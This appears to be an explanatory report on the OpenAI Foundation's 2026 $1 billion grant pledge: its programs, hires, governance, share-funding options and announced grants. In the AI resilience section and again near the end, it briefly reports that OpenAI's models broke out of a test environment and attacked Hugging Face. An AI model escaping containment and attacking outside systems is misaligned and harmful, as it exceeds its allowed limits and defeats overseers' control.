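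The model safety plan, which concerned AI systems themselves, covered independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on preventing safety problems or catching them early. The Foundation would be in the unusual position of paying outsiders to look for faults in a class of products that its own company sells. A funder with money in the industry can still support honest tests, but the testers' independence would depend on who chooses them and whether they can publish bad results, neither of which Taylor discussed.

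Altman described the program as part of a change in how people should approach AI safety. In remarks quoted by Business Today (2026), he said it was critical to "include a resilience-style approach". Safety work at an AI company is mostly meant to stop its models from doing harm, while a resilience approach is meant to help society withstand the harm that will occur anyway, perhaps from another company's model. By June the program had added cybersecurity to its areas and was finalizing its first large set of grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

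**Jobs and economic impact.** The Foundation had no plan for this area. It had "begun engaging" with unions, small business owners, economists, policymakers and others, and intended to put "substantial resources" behind the best ideas. The Next Web noted that the Foundation named no specific programs and promised more detail in the coming weeks. The Foundation provided some of that detail later that spring, when it announced an initial $250 million for economic work.

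Even so, jobs and the economy became less prominent. On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three "initial priority programs": life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. In an August 2026 post, *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju wrote that the Foundation was "examining" how AI will shape jobs and the economy. The $250 million shows that the Foundation had not abandoned the subject, but its home page in October did not mention that jobs had been one of the four areas in the pledge.

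**Community programs.** The Foundation already ran the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million program of grants to community nonprofits that it started in 2025 on the advice of its Nonprofit Commission. The commission was a temporary board that made nonbinding recommendations, and its members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. It urged OpenAI to give the nonprofit much more money and to consult communities widely about how AI affects them.

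In March, Taylor promised a final round of grants from the original fund and "more detail on what comes next". In June, the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 2026, or 5 percent of the $1 billion. Taylor's sentence gave equal prominence to community programs and life sciences, but community programs receive a much smaller share of the announced money.

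### The people hired to spend the money

A foundation needs staff to find good projects, check applicants and follow up on grants. The March note named five people to begin building that staff. Three of the five had worked at OpenAI.

Jacob Trefethen, who runs life sciences, is the only one of the five whose previous job was making large grants. He came from Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants. According to Inside Philanthropy, his projects there included screening for sickle-cell disease and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterial infection that he says kills 600,000 people a year. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Beaty noted that this community has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over AI.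 Trefethen's hiring suggests that the dispute did not stop the Foundation from recruiting from the movement's largest institutions.

Wojciech Zaremba, the head of AI resilience, is one of the few OpenAI founders who had stayed at the company. He knows how advanced models work and has publicly urged rival laboratories to test one another's systems for safety. He also spent about a decade helping to build the products whose effects his program is meant to address. That experience helps him decide which risks matter, but it makes him less of an outsider than the heads of most safety funders.

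Anna Makanju joined the Foundation in mid-April to lead AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, which helps nonprofits use AI. She had been OpenAI's vice president of global impact and had earlier worked at the Pentagon, the National Security Council, SpaceX and Facebook. Taylor did not list her program among the four areas he named for the $1 billion, and in March he described it only when announcing her appointment. When the program opened in August, Makanju gave it three priorities: using AI in essential services, helping civil society groups adopt it responsibly, and building tools that many groups can share. Its first commitment was $100 million for a health project, twice the size of that year's community fund.

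The Foundation hired the other two to help run the organization. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had held senior posts at the accounting firm Deloitte, at Twitter and at the travel company Inspirato. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member of OpenAI who had also led teams at Oracle and Dropbox.

Taylor said the board was still looking for someone to fill the most senior job, an executive director who would oversee the grantmaking and manage the program heads. Inside Philanthropy found the post still empty on 23 June. The list of announcements on the OpenAI Foundation's website on 23 November 2026 includes new board members, grants and programs, but no executive director. Someone may have taken the job without an announcement, but that would be odd for a post the Foundation had publicly advertised. The search had most likely lasted at least eight months by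 then, two thirds of the period the pledge covers.

The Foundation can make grants without an executive director because its board can approve them, and one director, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. But in August, five months after the pledge, the Foundation was still hiring for more than 20 roles. These included a head of its Alzheimer's work, its most detailed program, and a head of grant operations, who would manage payments and build the systems for making grants "at a new scale in philanthropy". A few very large grants to established institutions are therefore more likely than many small ones, since a small staff can handle them more easily.

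### Taylor's account of what the Foundation is for

Taylor was co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and now runs Sierra, an AI startup. He has explained the Foundation's purpose on three main occasions, with a different emphasis each time.

In October 2025, Taylor argued that the company and the Foundation would both advance OpenAI's mission, and that business success would fund charity because the Foundation's shares would gain value as the company grew. This is a strong argument because the Foundation's stake is so large. A 10 percent rise in the company's share price in March 2026 would have added about $18 billion to the stake's value, or eighteen times the pledge.

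The problem that Not For Private Gain raised about the warrant also applies to the Foundation's ordinary shares, since the Foundation gains from whatever raises their price. Taylor's answer in October was that the Foundation controls the company and that both have the same mission, so commercial success and the mission "advance together". That may be true most of the time, but it would fail when the profitable decision is also the riskier one, such as releasing a model before its tests are complete. Taylor did not discuss such a case.

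In March 2026, Bret Taylor explained what the Foundation would do with its money. He wrote that "building powerful systems to benefit humanity" was only part of the mission, and gave the Foundation two tasks: to help people use AI on hard problems so that its benefits reach them, and to prepare society for the new problems that AI brings. Life sciences and the later civil society program belong mainly to the first task and AI resilience to the second, while work on jobs could belong to either.

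In this account, the company builds AI and the Foundation spreads the benefits and deals with the harms. Taylor did not mention the Foundation's control of the company, although he had made it central in October. The omission may mean little in a note about grants, but someone who read only that note would take the Foundation for an ordinary grantmaker with a wealthy backer. Its power to appoint the company's directors may affect the mission more than $1 billion in grants can. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that people look at the money but should also ask whether OpenAI's product is "serving humanity as they envisioned".

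Taylor discussed control again on 11 May, when he testified in federal court in Oakland in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the nonprofit and the company still had the same mission and that it was "still front-and-center", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. He also said the nonprofit's board still controlled both organizations, despite its minority stake. He linked OpenAI's earlier case for raising capital to the mission, saying the new structure "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission over time" because the company could now attract many kinds of investors.

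He seems to have meant that a laboratory short of money might fail before it built AGI, and would then have no influence over how AGI turned out. The argument supports raising capital, but it is less relevant to the Foundation, since a company can be well funded whether or not a charity owns part of it.

The next day Taylor said he had been surprised by the offer that Musk's group made for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. He explained that a group of for-profit investors was trying to buy the nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", as Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW. Taylor's remark questioned Musk's consistency but did not address whether OpenAI had kept to its own purpose.

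Outside the courtroom, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff rejected Taylor's account. He told reporters that the original nonprofit existed to develop safe AGI, while the new Foundation does not develop AGI and has no expertise in AI safety. He was right that the Foundation does not do the research itself, but his claim about expertise was too strong, since Zico Kolter, a specialist in AI safety, already sat on its board. If ensuring that AGI benefits humanity means building it inside a charity, the Foundation has given up that work. But grants and control of the company can both count if the mission is to make sure that the benefits arrive, by whatever route. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI.

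Taylor chairs the Foundation's board and also sits on the board of OpenAI Group. He signed the October post as chair of "the OpenAI Board of Directors" and the March note as chair of the Foundation's board. As the Foundation's chair he serves its charitable purpose, but as a company director he must also weigh shareholders' returns. If he is right that business success and the mission advance together, these duties should rarely conflict.

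Like Taylor, every other Foundation director except Kolter had a vote on the company's board in June 2026. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY later joined both boards, the OpenAI Foundation announced. In September the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but became only a nonvoting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation. Christiano and Kolter, unlike Taylor, can judge the company's decisions without having first voted on them as members of its board.

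## How can shares pay for $1 billion of grants?

The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to the New York Times account of its tax filing that Slashdot quotes. This was 1.4 percent of the $1 billion Taylor later pledged. Almost everything the Foundation has gained since then is unlisted stock in OpenAI Group. Laboratories that receive grants can't pay their researchers in shares, so the Foundation needs cash from someone else to make grants on this scale.

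Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit paid for grants with money it already had in the bank. In 2024 it took in $691,271, nearly all of it investment income, and spent $7.8 million, according to its tax return. The return shows no sales of securities, no money from the company and no loans.

### Selling shares

The Foundation could most directly raise the money by selling part of its stake to investors. OpenAI's employees have sold stock through tender offers. The buyer sets a price and a maximum amount, and eligible holders decide by a deadline how much to sell. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock in late 2024 from staff who had received it more than two years earlier. That offer was larger than the pledge, even though OpenAI was then worth only $157 billion. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation could raise $1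 billion by selling about one in every 270 of its shares.

The company can also buy shares itself. After its March 2026 funding round, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. A buyback uses money the company could have spent on computing power. But if the company cancels the shares it buys, everyone who did not sell owns a slightly larger percentage of the company. A $7 billion buyback at that valuation would raise a 22 percent stake to about 22.2 percent.

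A stock market listing would bring in many more buyers for the shares. Altman called it "the most likely path" on the day of the recapitalization, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), though he later ruled it out for 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. Banks that manage a listing usually ask large shareholders not to sell for about six months afterward, so the Foundation might have to wait to sell.

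The Foundation can sell ordinary shares without giving up control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation appoints the company's directors through a separate class of stock, Class N, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that power. The Foundation must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. Sales of ordinary shares are not on that list. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which is unlikely to cover a $1 billion share sale.

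Other limits may still apply to a sale. The directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, so they could not sell its shares to a friendly investor for much less than they are worth. Private companies also commonly restrict who may buy their stock. The Foundation's shares may carry such restrictions, but the California agreement does not give their resale terms.

### Other ways to raise the money

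OpenAI Group could give the Foundation cash. It already owes the Foundation free services and staff time under the California agreement. These lower the Foundation's costs, but they don't clearly include money for grants to a hospital or university.

The Foundation would bear only part of the cost of a cash gift from the company. If the company gave away $1 billion and its value fell by the same amount, a 22 percent shareholder would lose $220 million and the other owners would lose $780 million. The other owners would have reason to object, and the company's directors must weigh their interests.

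Dividends go to all shareholders in proportion to their shares, so they are an expensive way to fund just one. For a 22 percent owner to receive $1 billion, OpenAI would have to pay out about $4.5 billion, of which $3.5 billion would go to Microsoft, employees and other investors. OpenAI raises tens of billions of dollars a year from investors, so it has little reason to pay them dividends.

Borrowing would let the Foundation keep all its shares for now. A bank could lend it $1 billion with some of the stake as security, and at 6 percent interest the loan would cost $60 million a year. This would leave the Foundation with more money than selling shares now if the shares gain more than 6 percent a year. If the share price falls, the lender can demand more security or take the shares, but that risk is small for a $1 billion loan against a stake worth about $270 billion. The Foundation would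 eventually have to repay the loan, most likely by selling shares.

The Foundation could also give shares directly to grantees. A large university with its own investment office could hold the shares and sell them later, but a food bank would struggle to value them, find a buyer or get any permission the sale required. Grantees would also bear the price risk, since a $10 million grant in stock would be worth $5 million if OpenAI's value halved before they could sell.

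The Foundation has already found cash for grants. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, almost three times what it had at the start of that year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. A spokesperson said that the OpenAI shares would support the Foundation's mission, but the article does not specify whether the money came from a share sale, the company or a lender.

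The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should show where the money for the grants came from, because the form has separate lines for sales of securities, contributions from related organizations, investment income and loans. OpenAI signed the 2024 return in November 2025. On the same schedule, it would sign the 2026 return in late 2027, months after the pledge's deadline.

### Why the 5 percent rule does not apply

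The pledge is small compared with what a private foundation of this size would have to spend. The table compares it with the $25 billion commitment and with a 5 percent annual payout at three valuations. The last row uses the midpoint of the estimated range for the stake's value in November 2026.

| Value of the Foundation's holdings | $1 billion pledge | $25 billion commitment | 5 percent payout |
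|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion (October 2025, shares only) | 0.8% | 19% | $6.5 billion |
| $167 billion (December 2025, with share rights) | 0.6% | 15% | $8.4 billion |
| $270 billion (November 2026, shares only, est.) | 0.4% | 9% | $13.5 billion |

If the Foundation spent $6.5 billion a year, it would complete the $25 billion commitment in just under four years. It isn't required to spend at that rate because it is a public charity. It qualifies as one through the public support test, which is based on a charity's income, so it can own $270 billion of stock and still pass.

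The test is easier to pass by selling shares than by the other routes. It counts dividends as nonpublic support but excludes gains from selling assets. From 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit had $7.7 million in public support, so it could have received at most about $15.4 million in dividends and other investment income before its public share fell below the required third. A $1 billion dividend would have cut that share from 86.75 percent to 0.8 percent, while selling $1 billion of stock would have left it unchanged.

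A $1 billion cash gift from OpenAI Group would be nearly as damaging. The test counts one private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, so the public share would have dropped to about 2.8 percent. However, a charity can exclude an "unusual grant" from the calculation, and one with a public share of at least 10 percent can still qualify based on its particular circumstances. There are also other kinds of public charity, but a share sale avoids the problem entirely.

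If the Foundation lost its public charity status, it would also be subject to the 20 percent limit on private foundations' business holdings. At the closing, it would have had to dispose of almost a quarter of its shares, worth about $30 billion. By November 2026, dilution had reduced its stake to 21 or 22 percent, but it would still have had to sell $12 billion to $25 billion of shares.

The Class N stock would be a bigger obstacle. Tax law normally measures voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's board. A private foundation in that position would probably have to give up control of the company as well as some of its wealth.

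### Spending now or later

The Foundation's main financial reason to delay selling shares is that their value has risen quickly. If it had sold $1 billion of stock at the closing, it would have given up shares worth about $2 billion a year later.

But waiting is worthwhile only if the shares gain value faster than each dollar of grants becomes less useful. Suppose the shares rise 10 percent in a year, so $1 becomes $1.10. If a grant made next year does 5 percent less good per dollar than one made now, the Foundation gains slightly by waiting, because $1.10 then does as much good as about $1.05 today. If it does 20 percent less good, $1.10 then does only as much good as 88 cents today, and the Foundation should spend the money now.

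Whether the Foundation can wait for a better share price probably depends on the program. Research on Alzheimer's disease will still be valuable in five years, although patients will suffer from the delay. AI resilience is more urgent and can't wait for the best price, since biosecurity defenses are worth much less after the outbreak they were meant to stop. The program also prepares society for failures of AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain.

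Taylor defended the recapitalization by saying it gave the nonprofit major resources "before AGI arrives". His argument also supports spending early, because the Foundation would lose the main advantage he described if it held its shares until after AGI arrives.

The better argument for patience is that the Foundation was still short of senior staff and not ready to spend much more. A payout of $6.5 billion would be about 850 times what the nonprofit gave away in 2024. Staff who have never worked together could waste a lot of money if they had to spend it that fast, or give it to large institutions just because they can absorb it. This justifies a slow first year, but the argument weakens the longer the senior posts stay empty.

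Keeping votes is a weak reason for the Foundation to delay selling shares. Its power to appoint directors comes with its Class N stock, and $1 billion of ordinary shares is a tiny part of its stake. The right to sue over the company's public benefit duty requires holding only 2 percent of the stock, so the Foundation could sell about nine tenths of its shares before losing that right.

Relying on one company's share price is risky for any charity. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its performance for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections. Investors who valued the company at $1.25 trillion were paying about 25 times that revenue, so they were expecting a lot of growth.

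The next table shows what the Foundation's budget would be if OpenAI's value halved, stayed at its November 2026 level, or doubled, assuming the Foundation keeps its current percentage of the company. The warrant would pay nothing in any of the three cases.

| | Value halves | November 2026 | Value doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | $625 billion | $1.25 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| The stake | $135 billion | $270 billion | $540 billion |
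| Budget at 5 percent a year | $6.75 billion | $13.5 billion | $27 billion |
| Part of the stake needed for $1 billion | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Part of the stake needed for $25 billion | 19% | 9% | 5% |

If OpenAI lost half its value, the Foundation could still afford the $1 billion pledge and even the larger $25 billion commitment. Its stake would be too small to cover the $25 billion only if OpenAI's value fell below about $116 billion, which is less than the company was worth in late 2024. The greater danger is that a crash might leave no buyers for unlisted shares. The Foundation would then own valuable shares but be unable to pay grants it had already approved, unless it had kept enough cash.

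The Foundation can reduce this risk without rushing its grants by selling shares now and spending the proceeds later. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. If the Foundation sold $25 billion of stock and put the money in government bonds, it could fund its whole commitment whatever happened to OpenAI. It would still have the warrant and over 90 percent of its current shares.

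A sale that large would have the Foundation competing with the company for investors, since the company was also raising money. Investors might take a big sale by the controlling owner as a sign that the Foundation expected the price to fall. The Foundation could avoid much of this by selling a fixed amount every few months, on a schedule it announced in advance.

### The incentive to protect the share price

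Holding one company's stock could also affect how the Foundation judges that company. If its Safety and Security Committee delayed a model and the delay lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $2.7 billion, nearly three times the pledge. Directors weighing such a delay could tell themselves that releasing the model serves humanity because the higher share price will pay for medical research.

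The California agreement is meant to rule this reasoning out. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a strict reading the directors may not consider its gains. But the mission is to benefit all of humanity, and a director could argue that the grants are part of it. The rule would be stronger if it explicitly barred directors from treating the Foundation's future grant budget as a reason to release a model.

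The same conflict could affect the grants. The Foundation's model safety program is supposed to support what Taylor called "new and stronger industry standards". If a strict standard lowered OpenAI's value by half a percent, the Foundation would lose about $1.35 billion, more than it expected to invest in its first year. A standard that mainly burdened OpenAI's competitors could make the Foundation richer. Nothing suggests that the Foundation has chosen grants for their effect on OpenAI's value, but outside experts would have reason to check whether it has.

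A reasonable argument for keeping the shares anyway is that if OpenAI becomes much more powerful, society will probably face larger problems from AI, and the Foundation will have more money to deal with them. A charity that held only government bonds would have the same budget however disruptive AI became. The stake is therefore a hedge against harms that grow with OpenAI's success, such as job losses caused by its products.

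The insurance fails when the harm damages the company. If one of OpenAI's models caused a disaster, lawsuits and new regulation could drive down the share price just when the Foundation needed money to respond. The insurance would also fail if a competitor built the dominant AI system and OpenAI lost its customers. Both risks are reasons to sell some of the stake early. Selling half would also cut the Foundation's loss from a safety delay, from $2.7 billion to $1.35 billion in the example above.

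Some charities operate successfully with this kind of concentration. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the makers of best-selling diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and uses its ownership to fund scientific research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. Its directors can therefore judge the companies without also running them, and its grantees know roughly how much money to expect.

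## Where has the money gone?

When Taylor announced the pledge, the Foundation had almost no experience of giving away large sums. In 2018 it spent its money mostly on running a research laboratory, which the for-profit arm then took over. By 2024 the nonprofit had nearly stopped raising money, receiving $4,433 in contributions that year, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story carried by Telemundo Nebraska.

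| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $51 million | All expenses |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | All expenses |
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Grants |
| 2025 | about $41 million | Grants |
| April to early December 2026 | $1 billion | Grant commitments approved, only partly paid |

### The Nonprofit Commission and the People-First AI Fund

Nearly all of the 2025 grants came from one program, the People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI started on the advice of its Nonprofit Commission. According to Fortune (2026), the commission wanted more money for the nonprofit and wanted OpenAI to base its grants partly on what communities told it about AI.

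OpenAI promised $50 million in July 2025 and took applications from 8 September to 8 October (OpenAI, *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation*, 2025). Nearly 3,000 organizations applied. In December the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of roughly $195,000 each. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) described these as the first grants under the Foundation's new name. The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend the money on salaries or rent as well as on AI.

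The other $9.5 million followed in the spring of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists only six recipients, so the average grant was about $1.6 million, eight times the first-round average. Five of the six work in health. Among them, Dollar For helps patients apply to hospitals' financial assistance programs and has cleared more than $150 million of medical debt, and Every Cure looks for new uses for approved drugs by scoring about 3,000 of them against some 18,500 diseases. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI.

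The Foundation then ran the fund again with another $50 million. Applicants generally needed an annual budget of between $500,000 and $10 million, which excluded universities and large charities. On 1 October it named 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C. (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The average grant rose to about $307,000, nearly a third of annual spending for a group that spends $1 million a year. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that help renters understand their rent records and respond to eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. Recipients may use any company's AI products or none.

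The commission got much of what it asked for on money, but consultation is harder to judge. The Foundation says community feedback shaped the second fund's priorities, and it has invited people, through its jobs program, to describe how AI is changing their work. But the community fund is a small part of the $1 billion, and the Foundation has not explained how outsiders influence the rest.

### Grants and programs since March 2026

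The next table lists what the Foundation has announced since the pledge. Some entries are grants to named organizations, and others are budgets for programs that had not yet chosen recipients.

| Date in 2026 | Program | Sum | Recipients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | AI for Alzheimer's | over $100 million | Six research institutions | Causes, new drugs, data, biomarkers |
| Spring | People-First AI Fund, end of first fund | $9.5 million | Six nonprofits | Health care and local journalism |
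| 27 May | Economic futures | $250 million | None named | Measuring and easing AI's effects on work |
| Early June | AI resilience | over $130 million | None named | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| About August | Early detection of outbreaks | $17.2 million, probably part of the $130 million | SecureBio | Faster warning of new pathogens |
| 13 August | AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy | $100 million | Common Health Coalition | Hepatitis C treatment in four states |
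| 10 September | Forecasting for smallholder farmers | not in the total below | | AI forecasts for small farms |
| 15 September | Public Data for Health | over $125 million | Nonprofits and universities | Open scientific datasets |
| 21 September | Voice technology | not in the total below | | Wider access to AI, starting with speech |
| 1 October | People-First AI Fund, second fund | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | Community services, arts, journalism |
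| October or November | Cities | up to $50 million | | Helping cities serve residents |

The announcements total about $765 million, excluding the farming, voice and cities programs. The OpenAI Foundation lists the farming and voice programs on its home page without a sum. The cities program is a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation, so the OpenAI Foundation's share depends on how the two funders split the cost.

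Jobs account for about 33 percent of the $765 million, life sciences for 29 percent, civil society and community groups for 21 percent, and AI resilience for 17 percent. About $400 million has gone to programs with at least some named recipients. Roughly four fifths of that is for health, counting the largest civil society grant, which is also a health project.

### What the health money buys

Trefethen (2026) announced the first large grants in April in *AI for Alzheimer's*. He wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalise" more than $100 million for six institutions, an average of about $17 million each. He named several collaborators but did not say how much each would receive.

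One recipient, the Arc Institute in California, wants to find out which combinations of causes produce Alzheimer's. Its researchers grow organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue, and expose them to different genetic and environmental risk factors. They train an AI model on the results and use it to choose the next experiment. Alzheimer's appears to have many interacting causes, and no laboratory could test every combination, so a model that picks the most informative ones could save years of work. The model could also mislead the researchers if organoids, which grow for months, behave differently from a brain that has aged for decades.

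Other Alzheimer's money supports work that drug companies have little reason to pay for. Trefethen gives the examples of lithium orotate and an off-patent shingles vaccine, which both have suggestive evidence behind them. A company that proved an off-patent treatment worked would struggle to recover the cost of the trial, because competitors could sell the same product. This is a good use of charitable money, because doctors would learn something even from a negative result, and companies are unlikely to run the trials themselves.

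The $125 million Public Data for Health program has the same rationale. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that many valuable datasets are never created because no single institution gains enough from creating them. The paper describes three of the program's projects.

OpenADMET will build datasets on how the body absorbs, distributes and gets rid of small-molecule drugs. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers could not predict this behavior. The project will also run blinded competitions, in which teams submit predictions before they see the laboratory results. This allows a fair comparison of methods, because teams can't adjust their models to fit the answers. Biologists used the same approach for predicting protein structures, and it showed how far DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had moved ahead of other systems.

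CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs. A company that seeks approval for a drug compiles a Common Technical Document, which covers animal toxicity, manufacturing and its correspondence with the FDA. Little of this reaches published papers, so another company can repeat an expensive mistake without knowing it. The project depends on companies agreeing to hand over the files, so it may not work. If it succeeds, it will open the kind of closed data that Taylor mentioned in March without giving examples.

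The University of North Carolina will use its grant to study personalized cancer vaccines. Doctors design such a vaccine by sequencing a patient's tumor and predicting which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The researchers will measure those targets directly in hundreds of tumors, and how strongly the immune system responds to each. They will then publish the data without patients' identities so other groups can train better prediction models.

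All of these are research grants, which may take a decade to help any patients. The $100 million for the Common Health Coalition should produce results sooner, because it concerns hepatitis C, which doctors have been able to cure for more than ten years. Two thirds of Americans with the disease still remain untreated, as Makanju wrote when she announced the grant. Many drop out between diagnosis and treatment. The coalition plans to give care teams AI tools that search medical records for these patients and help staff decide whom to contact first.

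The project aims to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. That goal is more testable than any other the Foundation has announced, though Makanju set no deadline. A doubling would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because $100 million would also pay for many nurses and outreach workers. A comparison with similar states outside the program would help separate the effect of the software from that of the money.

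### The jobs money has no named recipients

The largest single sum, an initial $250 million for work on AI and the economy, has produced the fewest visible results. The Foundation committed the money on 27 May, and Reuters described it as the Foundation's first such commitment. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba divided the program into measuring economic change, helping workers through it, and designing new ways to share the gains.

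Siddarth and Zaremba want the program to pay for better measurements of AI's effects, because labor statistics might miss much of what AI does. A free digital service, for example, can make people better off without raising anyone's wages. The program would also support wage-loss insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. They are cautious about retraining, where they say the evidence is mixed. For the longer term, they want pilots and designs for public wealth funds, like those of Norway and Alaska, that could pay citizens a share of the profits from AI.

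Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year", but by 23 November the OpenAI Foundation's news list had no headlines about jobs. The $250 million is therefore best understood as a budget. It also covers work by the Foundation's own staff, so not all of it will become grants.

### AI resilience

The resilience program matters most for judging the pledge against the mission, because it is the part that deals with dangers from AI itself, but it has the fewest public details. In early June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and would share them publicly "soon". On 1 October, the Foundation's home page still linked to that essay as the program's latest news.

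Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe enough for homes through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories. He writes that early OpenAI staff believed the benefits of AI depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He now considers alignment one part of a larger task that also needs outside research, public infrastructure and cooperation across the industry.

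The only resilience grant whose recipient, size and conditions are all public is for **biosecurity**. SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent engineered pandemics, received $17.2 million for its Detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs.

Most disease tests look for one known pathogen, so they can miss a virus that somebody has designed to be unfamiliar. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and lets researchers search them for anything unusual. Early in an outbreak, very little of the genetic material in a city's wastewater would come from a new virus, so the method has to read an enormous number of fragments. SecureBio plans to reach an average of 80 billion read pairs a week, each pair being one fragment read from both ends. If one fragment in a billion came from the virus, a week's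 sequencing would pick up about 80 viral fragments.

With the grant, usable results should also be ready three days after a sample is taken, instead of fourteen. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about thirteenfold in the eleven days saved, so health officials could respond when there were 1,000 cases instead of 13,000.

Most of the improvement will come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has processed far fewer because supplies are expensive. The money will also extend the nasal swab program to three more cities and pay outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take far more money, so the grant pays for a demonstration that governments or other funders could later expand.

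SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for their ability to help people make biological weapons. The Foundation's grant can be spent only on detection work, and it places no limits on what any part of SecureBio may research, publish or say. The team that tests models has its own leadership and budget. Other resilience grants may carry the same conditions, but their terms are not public.

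At $17.2 million, the SecureBio grant is about 13 percent of the $130 million. The remaining $113 million or so has no public recipients.

In August, five months into the pledge year, the OpenAI Foundation was still hiring someone to build its **model safety** program. The job notice, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, describes a "founding grantmaker" who would find safety projects, investigate them and recommend grants to the board. The Foundation had nobody whose main job was to decide which safety research to support, though it could make safety grants without this person, and some of the $130 million may have gone to such grants.

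The Foundation also plans to give the program's grantees computing power and access to AI models, partly by arrangement with OpenAI Group, according to another of its job notices, *Program Officer, AI Resources*. Independent researchers often can't afford enough computing power to study advanced models. If suppliers run short of computing capacity, these resources could help safety researchers more than an equal amount of cash.

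OpenAI Group already has to give the Foundation the models and services the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation passed on free model access worth $50 million at retail prices to its grantees and counted it at that value, it would be $50 million closer to its $1 billion target without having spent anything. Nothing indicates that the Foundation counts grants this way, but it has not published a rule against doing so.

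The program plans independent research into how AI affects the learning, development and relationships of **children and young people**. Zaremba wants the findings to inform both safety standards for AI products and decisions by schools and families. In **cybersecurity**, the program intends to help organizations that can't afford strong defenses. No grants in either area are public.

### Money that came from the company

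OpenAI Group runs its own giving programs on many of the same subjects, but that money doesn't count toward the Foundation's pledge. In September 2026, the company committed $1 billion to protecting essential services in the United States from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The program offers operators of those services AI tools, training and technical help, and the company plans to expand it to other countries. The announcement came two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

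The company also funds outside research. In August it chose 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience, announced in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One grant went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

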